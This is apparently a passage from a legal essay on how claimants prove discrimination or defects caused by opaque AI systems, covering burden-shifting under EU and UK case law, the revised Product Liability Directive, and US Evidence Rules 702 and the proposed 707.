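American claimants can demand extensive evidence before trial, but in most cases they bear the burden of proof. European claimants usually have weaker rights to demand documents, and EU law partly compensates by shifting that burden. Under the sex equality directive, a claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the employer must then prove there was none.

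The idea comes from earlier cases, and one of them fits opaque models well. The Danish company Danfoss paid individual supplements under a system that its employees could not understand, and men in the same pay grades earned 6.85% more than women on average. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice held that where a pay system totally lacks transparency, women need only show such a difference across a relatively large number of employees. The employer must then prove that the system does not discriminate. Ana could argue that a hiring model nobody can explain is just as opaque, and that a 20-point difference in invitations should shift the burden of proof. *Danfoss* was about pay, so a court would have to extend it to hiring.

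She would still need the invitation figures. In *Meister* (2012), a Russian-born engineer applied twice for a job at a German software company, which never interviewed her and refused to tell her whom it had hired. The Court of Justice held that EU law gave her no right to the successful applicant's file, but that a national court could consider the company's refusal to disclose anything when deciding whether to presume discrimination. An employer in the EU that refuses all information about its model therefore risks a presumption of discrimination, though the refusal alone may not be enough to shift the burden of proof.

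UK courts are more cautious. In *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021), a postman of Nigerian origin had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 other jobs at the company. Royal Mail did not call the people who had rejected him to testify. The UK Supreme Court held that the tribunal did not have to infer anything from their absence, and that he had to prove enough facts himself before the burden of proof moved to Royal Mail. Someone rejected 30 times by a program would face a similar difficulty.

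Once the burden of proof shifts to the employer, the employer will probably lose cases that tests of the model do not settle, such as the case of the woman rejected by a model that answers partly at random.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive has its own presumptions for people injured by defective products. It counts software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. Even after disclosure, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

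Suppose a surgical robot run by a trained model makes an unexpected movement and injures a patient, and no expert can tell from the weights why it moved. The patient could use the last presumption, but Ana could not, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. Its preamble excludes discrimination by itself as a ground for liability. In 2022 the European Commission proposed another directive to ease the burden of proof in claims over faulty conduct involving AI. That directive might have helped people like Ana, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

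### Rules 702 and 707

A claimant who gets the evidence must still persuade a judge to let the jury hear it. In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party calling an expert to show that her testimony more likely than not will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested asking whether a method can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong and how widely experts accept it.

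Removing Ana's gap and rerunning her model should pass easily, since the other side can repeat the test in a minute. Translating activations into English is riskier, because researchers know that the descriptions contain false claims and have not agreed on an error rate for cases like hers. Even a good method can fail the last requirement. If an expert tests the 2026 version of a language model to explain a 2024 rejection, or does not have the employer's instructions, a judge may conclude that the results do not apply to the case.

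Rule 702 may not apply if nobody testifies as an expert. For example, a personnel manager who does not know how an AI auditing program works might print its report that the hiring model ignores sex. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, worries about witnesses who only "pressed the button". It thinks the hearsay rule probably would not exclude such output either, because that rule exists to allow cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

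The committee therefore drafted Rule 707, which would apply the standards of Rule 702 to machine output offered without an expert. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 to publish the draft in May 2025, with the Justice Department dissenting. Some critics feared that the rule would encourage people to do without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that courts can already admit such evidence, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

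In May 2026 the committee decided not to send the rule forward for now. It preferred a new draft limited to artificial intelligence, under which a party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. A judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances, but the party would always have to give the other side reasonable notice. The personnel manager's report would probably fail under this draft.

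Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that it would be more than three years before any version could take effect. The committee planned to return to the subject at its next meeting, which the Judicial Conference of the United States (2026) scheduled for 15 October in Boston. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported in the autumn that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

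Much of Ana's evidence would not need the new rule. If she offers her score of 4, or a sentence in which a language model wrote that a year's absence suggests a lack of commitment, she is trying to prove what the program did, not that its opinion of her was correct. When a party does offer output as a correct opinion, judges can meanwhile use the existing rules to require evidence that the program produces accurate results, and to exclude a printout if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence.
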